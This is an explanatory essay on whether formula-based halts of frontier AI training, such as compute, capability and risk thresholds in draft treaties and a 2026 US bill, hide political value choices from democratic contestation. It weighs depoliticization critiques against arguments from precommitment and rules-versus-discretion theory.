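# Whether formula-based AI halts hide value choices from democratic contestation

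## What a formula-based AI halt is and what is disputed about it

A formula-based AI halt is a rule that requires developers to stop training their most advanced AI models once a measured quantity passes a limit fixed in advance. The quantity may be the computation used to train a model, the model's score on a test, or an estimate of the harm it could cause. When the limit is passed, nobody judges whether a halt is warranted, because whoever adopted the rule has already decided which measurements require one.

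Under a discretionary halt, a person or body assesses the situation and decides to stop. The AI company Anthropic carried one out in November 2026, when it postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. No numerical threshold triggered the halt or will end it. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any safety incident had caused the delay and warned that the company would extend it if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January.

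The proposals below come mostly from people who fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and doubt that anyone could keep control of it. A halt would also give people more time to deal with other problems, such as misuse or mass unemployment, so some people may support one without sharing that fear.

### How a halt runs, step by step

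Training is the automated process that adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of internal numbers on which its behaviour depends. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from very large datasets. Post-training then adapts the result. Frontier training is training at or near the level of the most capable models. It takes a great deal of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

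A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute includes a simple rule that prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP.

Somebody first has to choose a metric, the quantity the rule measures. Scher and colleagues chose the total number of operations in the run. They also had to decide how to count operations, since chips can calculate at different levels of precision. They use the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format or the raw total, whichever is higher.

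Someone then measures how much computation a run uses. Suppose a developer plans to run 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three weeks. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format, so at full speed the run would use roughly 1.8 × 10^24 operations. That is above the threshold, the value of the metric at which the rule takes effect. The developer may not start the run, and a government that discovers it already under way has to report it and halt it. But the total depends on how fast the chips are assumed to work. In their own cost estimates, Scher and colleagues assume half of full speed, which would bring the same run to about 0.9 × 10^24 operations. The run would then not be banned, but it would still be monitored under the treaty.

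The last step is the relaxation condition, which sets what must be true before the halt loosens. For a single run in breach, the condition is approval from the treaty's technical body. For the ban as a whole, Scher and colleagues leave the details open. They suggest requiring a field of alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of solving its problems, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. None of these conditions is numerical, so ending the halt would require judgement even though a calculation triggers it.

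### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold limits the number of operations used to train an AI system. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, a bill before the US Congress, includes one. According to The Standard's article *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty.

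Compute is attractive as the quantity to limit because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that beforehand, so they use compute as a proxy. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a run just under the limit two years from now could produce a model that would take nine times as much computation today. To address this, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, while the congressional bill would have an official adjust the threshold annually.

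A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do in tests. Amodei has floated checkpoints of this kind. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further or deploying it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a similar system of tiers using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. UA.News reports that the company regards perplexity as the closest thing to an IQ for models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

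Capability thresholds also have a timing problem. Testers can find that a model has crossed the threshold only once some version of it already has the ability in question. That may be too late for anyone who, like Scher and colleagues, wants to stop before a dangerous system exists.

A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. The clearest example comes from nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal of keeping the frequency of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 per year. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, cites this figure as a precedent for asking AI developers to keep risks below a stated level. The numbers in circulation for AI are personal estimates about the technology as a whole. Scher and colleagues quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent chance of catastrophe and Amodei's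 10 to 25 percent. A regulator could not use these estimates to decide whether a particular training run should go ahead.

### Two draft treaties and how automatic they are

Scher and colleagues' treaty creates a coalition led by the United States and China. These two states form an Executive Council, which can admit other states, and each member has a veto. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under the Council, which appoints the body's Director-General. The treaty treats training runs differently depending on their size.

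| Size of the training run | What the draft treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | A report beforehand with all code and data, only techniques from an approved list, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | A ban |

For further training of models that predate the treaty, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP. To allow verification, any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s has to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Running nonstop at full speed, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so small private clusters pose little threat to the ban.

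Only the ban above the top threshold is a formula-based halt. Between 10^22 and 10^24, either government's inspectors can refuse a run. If monitoring reveals worrisome capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can use its judgment, rather than a numerical rule, to order a pause of that run or a whole class of runs until it considers it safe to continue.

As exceptions to the ban, the technical body may authorise runs above 10^24 for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities the Director-General considers safe, unless a Council member vetoes the exception. The Director-General can also change the threshold immediately if inaction would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

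The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the Existential Risk Observatory set out in a 2025 paper, relies even less on numbers. It uses a compute threshold only as an "initial filter". AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and could add other metrics. Crossing it would trigger audits rather than a halt. Auditors would evaluate the model at intervals during its development, deliberately try to make it misbehave, and examine the company's security and management. The institutes would have to be convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk, whether through loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. If they concluded that the risk was unacceptable, the member states would have to ensure that development paused.

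This halt is discretionary, although a numerical threshold determines which systems it can apply to. The institutes may ask developers for a safety case, meaning evidence that risks stay below a quantified level, which could bring the halt closer to a formula. Somebody would still have to judge whether the evidence supported the risk estimate.

Only one kind of rule in the two drafts, the ban on training above a fixed amount of compute, stops training based on a measurement alone, and officials can grant exceptions even to that. Pure formulas are therefore rarer than the debate suggests. Often the number determines which developers must face a human decision, and an objection to halting by formula applies less strongly to those cases than to a flat ban.

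### Where matters stand at the end of 2026

Calls to stop or slow frontier training date back to at least March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. In 2026, by contrast, many of the calls came from inside the companies. In July, according to the American think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with him.

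Pacing is a looser idea than halting. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, treats it as a question of when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, says there are countless proposals and nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, rejects a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

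Amodei's requests to Congress are partly numerical. According to Diario TI, in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. He proposes no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. He does propose an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. Somebody would still have to decide which models count as much more capable. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a shorter wait of its own, which is 14 days according to La Nación, in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

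OpenAI's statement of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, is further from a rule. OpenAI accepts limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but, as UA.News notes, does not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a developer who broke the limits.

The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. According to Amodei, it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's existing commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Such evaluators would not stop a training run at a set numerical threshold.

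Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. As The Standard describes it, the House bill would pause the training, modification and fine-tuning of any system above a compute threshold until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Both versions are in committee. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judge in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear.

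A proposal from October would make a halt automatic without a formula. In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Nautilus interviewed two of the more than two dozen researchers behind it, statistician William Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday. They propose that, for perhaps ten years, manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. The hardware would make frontier training impractical, so nobody would need to measure a model against a threshold.

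No state or treaty appears to have adopted an automatic halt. The evidence is stronger for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, than for the rest of the world. Nautilus reported in the autumn that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The two treaties remain drafts, and when Scher and colleagues published theirs in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

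### The dispute

A halt burdens some people and protects others. Scher and colleagues say the drawbacks of their own treaty include forgone beneficial AI, losses to industry and the end of the American lead. The dispute is over what happens to such trade-offs when lawmakers or diplomats turn them into a number. Scholars of depoliticization, the moving of a contested decision out of open political argument, hold that using a number makes a political choice look like a technical finding and leaves nobody answerable for it. Defenders reply that openly adopting a rule in advance is a democratic decision, and often a more visible one than officials would later make at their discretion.

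Four questions divide them:

1. Does the formula contain value choices, which facts alone cannot settle because they depend on whose interests count and how much?
2. If it does, does a fixed number conceal those choices or expose them?
3. When the halt takes effect, does anyone have to explain it to a forum that can judge the explanation and impose consequences?
4. Can the public set the threshold, and can it reopen the rule afterwards?

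## The case that technical rules hide political choices

The argument against halting AI by formula grew out of older disputes over public borrowing, interest rates and toxic chemicals. Most of the people who developed it were not thinking about AI. They noticed that officials often blame a decision on a rule they picked themselves, or on science whose gaps they filled.

### Keeping control at one remove

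In a 2001 article on Tony Blair's Labour government in Britain, the political scientist Peter Burnham gave the standard definition of depoliticization as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". According to *New Labour and the politics of depoliticisation* (2013), he had in mind British governments' shift from intervening directly in the economy, through incomes policies, public ownership and central planning, to relying more on fixed rules. The rules gave governments credibility with financial markets and also, Burnham argued, let ministers off-load responsibility for unpopular decisions.

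A minister who raises interest rates can expect homeowners with mortgages to blame her. If an independent central bank raises them to meet an inflation target, she can say that the decision was not hers, even if her own government chose the target.

Burnham's later *Depoliticisation* (2015) stressed that this distance can "paradoxically enhance political control". The government still chooses the rule and the people who apply it, and it can usually change either. It gives up only the daily argument over each decision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would work similarly. An American president could tell an angry company that the treaty had stopped its training run, while the United States kept a veto over exceptions and over any lasting change to the limit.

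Burnham's account of the motive is less secure. *New Labour and the politics of depoliticisation* reports that several scholars think ministers would rather look in command, especially in an emergency such as a terrorist attack. A president who halted a dangerous training run might well want the credit. But the same paper cites research suggesting that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning approval. Strange (2024), in *Depoliticisation, the management of money and the renewal of social democracy*, also finds ambiguities in Burnham's picture of Labour as committed to depoliticization. The critique doesn't depend on ministers' motives, however, because a rule can distance a decision from politics even if everyone who voted for it meant well.

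### Rules that tie ministers' hands

Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, thought scholars were using the concept of depoliticisation too loosely, and they distinguished three tactics that governments use. With institutional tactics, ministers delegate decisions to an arm's-length body. With rule-based tactics, they adopt an explicit rule that limits their own discretion. With preference-shaping, they persuade the public to expect less of government, for example by arguing that globalisation leaves no alternative. A formula-based halt is a rule-based tactic. The draft treaty would add an institutional tactic, because a technical body would do the measuring.

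Economic policy is the classic case of government by rule. Wamsley (2025), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, traces the justification to economists of the 1970s, who argued that politicians stimulate the economy to suit the electoral calendar, at the expense of long-term growth. They also argued that the stimulus loses its effect once firms and consumers learn to anticipate it and adjust their spending and investment. In theory, a government can avoid this problem by binding itself in advance, so a rule about public money looks like a fix for a technical fault in democracy.

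Labour's version was the "golden rule", under which the government would borrow only to invest over an economic cycle. The rule let a minister borrow to build a school but not to pay its teachers, and officials had to decide when a cycle began and ended. Someone who thinks teachers matter more than buildings has a political objection to the rule, even though it sounds like good housekeeping. If she raises that objection when the teachers lose their jobs, the minister can reply that the rule left no choice.

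Such rules constrain politicians less than they seem to. Wamsley notes that British politicians frequently break or adjust the fiscal rules they set themselves while still appealing to fiscal discipline. Burnham's followers can take this as proof that ministers never lost control. A sceptic could answer that a rule politicians keep breaking in public is still part of politics.

Voters would find it harder to influence an international rule. Stone (2017), in *Global Governance De-Politicised*, applies the three tactics to international bodies and points out that there is no global citizenship with rights against a global government. She also suggests a fourth tactic, scientisation, in which reliance on experts turns them and their networks into governing institutions. She observes that international rules have to look neutral and universal, because states are unlikely to comply with a rule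 that openly favours some of them. A limit of 10^24 operations looks neutral because it is the same everywhere, but a country with leading AI companies gives up something quite different from a country with none. Stone writes mostly about voluntary standards and partnerships, so applying her account to a binding treaty with inspectors extends it beyond her main subject. She also thinks that rival experts and campaigners constantly contest official expertise, which leaves more room for opposition than the word "scientisation" suggests.

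### Why it matters that people can be opponents

People outside government can also take a question out of politics. Wood (2022) argues in *Rethinking depoliticisation* that the literature has looked too narrowly at what governments do. According to Wamsley, later research also looks for depoliticization in society at large and in how people talk about an issue. On this wider view, an AI company could depoliticize a halt by writing its own threshold into an internal policy before the government knew about it. A public debate could do the same if everyone treated the right threshold as a question for engineers.

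Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, summarise the political theorist Chantal Mouffe as arguing that open political conflict lasts only where institutions give the opposing sides standing as adversaries, meaning people whose policies you want to defeat but whose right to fight for them you accept. Suppose a halt delays a medicine that more capable AI might have helped to find. If lawmakers present the halt as a political decision, they treat a patient who needed the medicine as an opponent with a case, who can try to win next time. Presenting it as a scientific finding instead treats her objection as a failure to understand the science.

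The philosopher Jacques Rancière argues that politics begins when people whom the existing order does not count demand to be counted. When experts calculate the harms and benefits of a halt, they have already decided whose losses to count, so those left out would have to challenge the calculation itself.

People who have lost in this way may turn on the experts. Wamsley links the rise of populist parties to a backlash against technocratic government, and notes that these parties gained ground by reopening questions that governments had left to experts. This interpretation of recent history does not establish how much depoliticization contributed to the populist vote.

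### The science charade

Legal scholars have made the critique more concretely. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, Wagner (1995) argues that American agencies exaggerated science's role in setting limits on toxic substances "in order to avoid accountability for the underlying policy decisions".

Wagner's argument depends on what the physicist Alvin Weinberg called trans-science, meaning questions that can be asked in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. Suppose an agency wants to show that a low dose of some chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals. If none of *n* exposed animals develops a tumour, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so they would need about three million animals. Wagner cites an estimate that adds three million more for comparison, and researchers would have to feed all six million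 rodents for up to two years. Scientists instead give high doses to far fewer animals and extrapolate.

Wagner works through a hypothetical case. An agency wants to know what concentration of formaldehyde in drinking water gives people a one in a million risk of cancer. The target is itself a policy choice, but agencies usually state that one openly. The trouble starts when they try to turn the target into a concentration:

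1. Researchers give animals high doses. Someone has to decide whether to count every tumour or only the malignant ones, and science offers little guidance.
2. The researchers count the tumours and calculate the rate, which is ordinary science.
3. Someone chooses a curve to estimate what happens at low doses. Several curves are scientifically plausible.
4. Someone decides how animals compare with people. Agencies often assume, as a precaution, that people are a hundred times more sensitive.
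5. Scientists estimate how much water an adult drinks in a day.
6. Scientists propose plausible models of how the body absorbs the chemical, and someone picks one.

The choice of curve in step 3 can greatly change the estimated risk. Wagner cites a risk assessment of the sweetener saccharin in which estimates for the same exposure ranged from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancers per million, depending on the model. Although one figure counts deaths and the other cancers, they are about a million times apart. An official who always picked the cautious option and another who never did could announce very different limits without either making a scientific mistake, and the public would see only the final number.

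Wagner's real cases are less clear-cut. To set its 1978 standard for lead in the air, the Environmental Protection Agency needed a safe level of lead in the blood. It chose 30 micrograms per decilitre, though Wagner says that somewhat higher levels were equally plausible. The agency cited "prudent health policy" and the principles of preventive medicine, and explained that the level should be somewhat below 40 micrograms, where haemoglobin begins to decline, and further below 50, where the risk to the nervous system starts. The political scientist Shep Melnick, on whom Wagner relies, suspected that officials chose 30 partly because it was a round number 25 percent below the old threshold. The agency also had to decide how much a given amount of lead in the air raises the amount in the blood. Studies supported ratios from one to two, and the agency used two, which made the limit on lead in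 the air twice as strict as a ratio of one would have for the same permitted rise in blood lead.

Wagner thinks officials often did not mean to mislead anyone. Some handed the whole job to agency scientists, who either kept looking for answers that science could not give or filled the gaps with their own values. But she also thinks agencies have good reasons to keep up the charade. A technical explanation discourages the public from taking part, and American courts tend to defer to agencies on technical questions. Conrad (2003), in *The Reverse Science Charade*, calls her thesis "fundamentally correct in many cases", a more careful claim than Wagner's that the charade affects virtually every toxics rule since the late 1970s.

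Wagner's argument needs one adjustment before anyone applies it to AI. She counts as policy almost any decision that experiments do not settle, including guesses and intuitions, but a value choice is narrower. How sensitive people are to formaldehyde has a true answer, even if nobody knows it. While nobody knows, the value choice is whether to err towards a strict limit, which costs industry money, or a loose one, which may lead to deaths. A compute threshold raises the same problem in a worse form, because nobody can train a million models above the limit and count the catastrophes, and there is no equivalent of animal tests with rodents.

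### Four claims that need separate evidence

Writers in this tradition often conflate four claims about a rule. A critic has to prove different things to establish each claim, and a legislature that took the criticism seriously would need a different remedy for each.

| Claim | What a critic has to show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The rule contains value choices | People who agree on the facts could prefer another rule because they weigh interests differently | Nothing removes the choice, but someone can make it well |
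| The rule conceals them | A careful reader of the official explanation could not find the choice | Publishing the choice and the alternatives |
| Nobody answers for the result | No identifiable person has to explain it to a forum that can impose consequences | Giving a named official that duty |
| Later challenge is shut out | People who object have no workable way to change the rule | Appeals, review dates or a new vote |

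A rule can contain value choices without any of the other faults. In 1984, when the Environmental Protection Agency proposed new limits on airborne particles, it conceded that the standard required a judgement by its Administrator. According to Wagner, it then invited public comment on whether picking among several scientifically justified numbers was acceptable social policy. The agency had disclosed the value choice, a named official had to make it, and the public could object.

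The lead standard shows concealment without the two faults listed below it in the table. The agency did not say openly why it had settled on 30 micrograms, but it was plainly responsible for the standard, had to defend it in court against the lead industry, and could revise its air limits, as it did for ozone in 1979. A critic who alleges hidden value choices also has to show that the rule contains some.

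Even when a rule's trade-offs are public, there may be nobody who has to answer for it. A legislature might announce that it would rather lose ten years of medical progress than accept a certain risk from AI, and write a halt into law. By the time a company crosses the threshold, most of those legislators may have retired, and the official who reads the measurement can truthfully say that she had no discretion. The same problem can arise when no value choice is at stake. If an inspector miscounts the operations and halts a permitted run, the company may find that nobody has a duty to explain the error.

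A threshold can be impossible to challenge even when the reasons for keeping it are public. Under the draft treaty, one member of the Executive Council could block any lasting change to the threshold. That member's government might explain its reasons fully and defend them before its own parliament, but people in other countries who wanted a different threshold would still be unable to get one.

So evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others. Wagner's cases are mostly about concealment, and Burnham writes mainly about who takes the blame. Neither gives much support to the claim that a rule is beyond challenge once adopted, and Wamsley's account of fiscal rules counts against it.

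### Applying the critique to AI

Three recent works make related arguments about AI. None of them concerns halts.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper on military and safety-critical uses of AI, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations are deciding how much risk everyone else should bear. They say these groups justify the decisions by invoking an arms race with China and speculative threats to human existence.

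They contrast this with the ideas of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with estimating the risk. Whether to accept it depends on public values, and people may not value every harm by simple addition. On one scale he described, each further day that a person spends disabled costs society more than the day before. If *c(n)* is the cost of the *n*th day, then

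*c(1) + c(2) + … + c(365) > 365 × c(1)*

A formula that just adds up days of disability treats one person disabled for a year as equal to 365 people disabled for a day each, even if the first is considered worse. Starr associated that kind of arithmetic with autocracies, where officials assume the social cost of an accident is proportional to the expected direct harm and the decision becomes "rather automatic".

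That last phrase is compatible with automatic halts, because Starr's complaint was that nobody had consulted public values, and lawmakers could build those values into a threshold before the halt became automatic. Starr himself proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought comparable to the ordinary risks of living. Khlaaf and West also accept thresholds, but they want governments to set them through democratic deliberation, with nuclear power as the model. They say that elected representatives, regulators and experts largely settled American safety thresholds together. Wagner's account of scientists quietly making policy at the Environmental Protection Agency suggests that the process was less democratic than that, at least for toxic chemicals.

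Their argument needs some reworking before it applies to a halt. They fear that self-interested technologists will set thresholds too low for safety, so that the armed forces adopt unreliable AI too quickly, whereas a halt would err by stopping too much. Their objection to who decides still applies. A research institute that drafts a treaty around its own view of existential risk is also proposing how much risk the public should accept, even if it makes no money from the answer.

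*Regulatory Markets* (2026), by the academic Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, argues that many rules for AI are "deeply value-laden choices", because they trade gains in efficiency and innovation against risks to people's welfare and to economic or political stability. Legislatures struggle to write technical requirements quickly enough, so governments have turned to technical standard-setting bodies, where industry has great influence. As a result, people whom voters cannot remove make choices that elected bodies should make.

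Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the outcomes, sometimes as numbers, such as how often a bank may approve fraudulent transactions. Government-licensed private regulators would work out how to achieve them, and companies would have to buy these regulators' services. For a halt, a parliament might set the acceptable risk, and a licensed regulator might decide which measurement shows that a model has exceeded it.

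Wagner's formaldehyde case is a problem for this arrangement because the target there was also public, yet much of the policy was made in choosing the method. If a parliament chose a one-in-a-million risk and a private regulator chose the curve used to estimate it, the regulator's choice could affect the practical limit more than the parliament's. Government audits would help only if the auditors could tell which parts of the method were policy. Hadfield and Clark are right that public bodies should choose the outcomes, but for a halt the public would also need some say over the method.

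Gamba and colleagues apply Burnham's concept directly to AI agents, software that carries out tasks for its users. They look for precedents in ad blockers, recommendation systems, automated financial advice and spam filters. Volunteers once ran shared lists of addresses that sent spam, using fairly transparent criteria, and listed senders could dispute the decision. Large email providers later replaced much of this with classifiers trained on private data, and senders do not learn why a message failed to arrive. An industry forum with restricted membership became the main place for agreeing standards. Users received much less spam, but senders and smaller operators lost most of their organised ability to challenge the filtering.

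Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that their cases do not show whether better filtering required that loss. But the two can clearly occur together. If a closed technical body set the threshold for a halt and no disaster followed, that would not be evidence that the public still had any control over the threshold. Gamba and colleagues also argue that transparency alone is not enough. Google's documentation for its Chrome browser accurately lists what an ad blocker may do, but reading it does not let anyone change the list.

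Most of their cases concern companies that settled questions in their own interest. A halt enacted by a legislature would be more like their counterexample, rule-making by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which involves public comment periods, judicial review and the power to revise rules. Even there, they report, the commission gave way to industry opposition in 2025 and withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest in financial algorithms. Well-funded opponents can use the same channels that let the public contest a rule.

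### What the concept rules out

Scholars of depoliticization argue that taking a decision out of politics is itself a political act. One objection is that if every rule, agency and expert committee depoliticizes something, then calling an AI halt depoliticized does not distinguish it from anything else government does.

Burnham recognizes this danger and rejects the claim that depoliticization is everywhere as bland. Wamsley agrees that parts of the later literature are open to this criticism, but applies a version of it to Burnham too. Wamsley argues that Burnham's theory, which draws on a Marxist account of the state, cannot distinguish particular acts of depoliticization from what a capitalist state does in general. Fiscal rules raise a similar problem. If obeying a rule counts as depoliticizing spending, and breaking it counts as revealing the government's hidden control, nothing the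 government does could count against the theory.

A narrower definition of depoliticization avoids most of this. Wamsley cites a 2021 analysis by Stahl that treats it as an attempt to limit particular kinds of democratic pressure. Critics who use this definition have to say who lost which means of challenge. Gamba and colleagues do this for ad blocking. In the late 2000s, anyone could read the community's block lists, propose changes, or copy a list and run a different version. By 2019, Chrome was enforcing criteria from an industry coalition that Google had helped to found. Gamba and colleagues also describe the opposite process, politicization, in which an arrangement keeps a question open to challenge.

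In this sense, the concept excludes any change that leaves people at least as able to contest a decision as before, so whether it covers a halt depends on what the halt replaces. At present AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to stop and resume training, as Anthropic did with its delay in November 2026. A law that moved this decision to a legislature would give voters a say they now lack, even if the number in the law were highly technical. If the same law replaced a public regulator that heard objections to each halt and published its reasons, voters would lose some of their say.

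## The case that a pre-agreed rule is itself a democratic choice

Defenders of binding rules accept that a rule takes decisions away from later officeholders, but they think voters often have good reason to want that. In their view, a country that fixes in advance when AI training must stop still controls its AI policy. The arguments come from work in constitutional theory and economics on constitutions, central banks and public budgets, so the applications to AI below are extrapolations.

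### Rules that make self-government possible

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) took up an old complaint about constitutions. He asked how anyone can reconcile the consent of the governed with a convention that settled questions before later generations could consent, and why a minority of citizens should be able to block amendments.

His answer was that some rules create the power they seem to limit. The rule that bishops move diagonally doesn't take away chess players' freedom, because without such rules there would be no chess. Similarly, a majority cannot govern until rules fix who votes, when they vote and how votes become laws. If every new parliament had to settle those questions first, it would have little time for anything else, and whoever was in power could choose rules that kept them in power.

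A halt on AI training is not obviously a rule of this kind. Elections need election law, but a country can govern itself without a limit of 10^24 operations. To use Holmes's argument, a defender has to argue that the halt protects the conditions for self-government. People who fear superintelligence can argue that a halt keeps more decisions open than it closes, because a later parliament could lift the halt but could not undo the decision to build a system that nobody could control.

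This argument works only if the fear is justified, which many opponents of a halt dispute. It also leaves out what people lose by waiting. Even if Parliament repealed a halt after ten years, that wouldn't help a patient who had died in the meantime.

The political theorist Jon Elster raised a different difficulty in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). A majority that writes a rule into a constitution may be binding its opponents, or people who are not yet born, rather than itself. Elster therefore doubted a comparison he had done much to popularize, between a constitution and Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

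Calling a pre-agreed halt self-restraint is misleading, because it mainly restricts people who did not choose it. Suppose 60 percent of voters support a halt because they fear superintelligence. Few of them would ever have trained a frontier model. The rule restricts a handful of companies and the other 40 percent of voters, who wanted what those companies might have built.

In a philosophy dissertation, Rothwell (2025) rejects an assumption she finds on both sides of the debate, that a real commitment has to be self-imposed. If she is right, a rule can commit a whole country even though some of its citizens opposed it. But the 40 percent could accept that and still ask what gave the majority the right to commit them. The usual democratic reply is that they took part in the decision and can try to reverse it, but this works only if both are true of the halt.

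### Why a promised halt might not happen

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott showed that a government that always does what is best at the time can end up worse off than one that sticks to a rule. Their argument for binding rules does not depend on voters being foolish or politicians being corrupt.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The government does not want houses built there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, its best option is to protect them. People expect this, so they build, and army engineers later put up dams. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both the houses and the need for dams.

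A promised AI halt could fail in the same way. Suppose a government says it will stop any training run above some threshold. The leading developer is thinking about a data centre that would cost $80 billion and be useless for anything except a run above that threshold. The trained model would be worth $100 billion, but the run would also impose expected harm worth $60 billion on other people. (All these numbers are invented.)

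1. Before construction, the project is worth 100 − 80 − 60 = −40, so the country is better off without it.
2. After construction, the $80 billion has gone whether or not the run goes ahead. Finishing is now worth 100 − 60 = +40, and halting is worth nothing. A government that weighs the case at this point lets the run continue.
3. The developer sees this coming. It stands to make 100 − 80 = 20, so it builds.

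The country ends up $40 billion worse off than if the developer had believed the promise, even though the official who let the run continue made the right choice in her situation.

More generally, let *b* be the value of the trained model, *k* the cost of the data centre and *h* the expected harm to others. As long as the developer expects a profit (*b > k*), the promise fails whenever

*h < b < h + k*

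Once the run has started, the first inequality makes it worth finishing, even though the second means that starting it was a mistake. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, *x₁* is what people do first and *π₂* is the policy the government chooses later. A government that plans ahead accounts for *∂x₁/∂π₂*, the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour because people expect it. A government that waits takes *x₁* as given and ignores this effect. In the AI example, *x₁* is the decision to build.

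The same logic applies between countries. If Chinese officials expect the United States to spare its leading company once a halt becomes expensive, they have less reason to hold back their own companies.

If *h* is larger than *b* in the inequality, even a government with full discretion would stop the run after the data centre was built. So someone who thinks catastrophe is likely enough to outweigh any product doesn't need a binding rule to solve this problem. She needs officials who agree with her about *h*, and a rule helps mainly if she expects later officials to disagree. She would then be binding people with different beliefs, which is close to what worried Elster.

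Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple, so that everyone would notice when a policymaker broke one. They also wanted rules to be slow to change except in emergencies, and suggested that Congress could pass economic rules that took effect only after two years. A compute threshold is fairly simple, since people can understand a limit of 10^24 operations even if counting them takes work. But a two-year delay would suit a compute threshold badly, because at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a new limit would be well out of date before it took effect.

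The rule also has to stay in force when following it becomes difficult. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks what the equivalent of Ulysses's ropes would be for a political community. An ordinary statute binds weakly, because a Congress tempted to spare the leading developer could repeal it. A treaty or constitution that gives several parties a veto binds more strongly, but it gives later voters' wishes less weight. A defender of halts therefore has to decide how much commitment to give up so that later voters have more control.

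### When people disagree about the values themselves

Kydland and Prescott assume that society has a single agreed objective. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that they found the problem even in a society of identical households. That uniformity makes the result more surprising, but it also means that their proof is about people who want the same thing, and people who argue over AI halts often don't.

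The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron based his criticism of precommitment on that kind of disagreement. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argued that the Ulysses story misdescribes what happens when a constitution takes a question of rights away from later majorities. Ulysses knew that the Sirens would cloud his judgement, so he had himself tied up beforehand. Citizens who disagree about rights, by contrast, have thought about the question and reached different answers. Binding them makes one side's answer permanent, even though they may later change their minds for good reasons.

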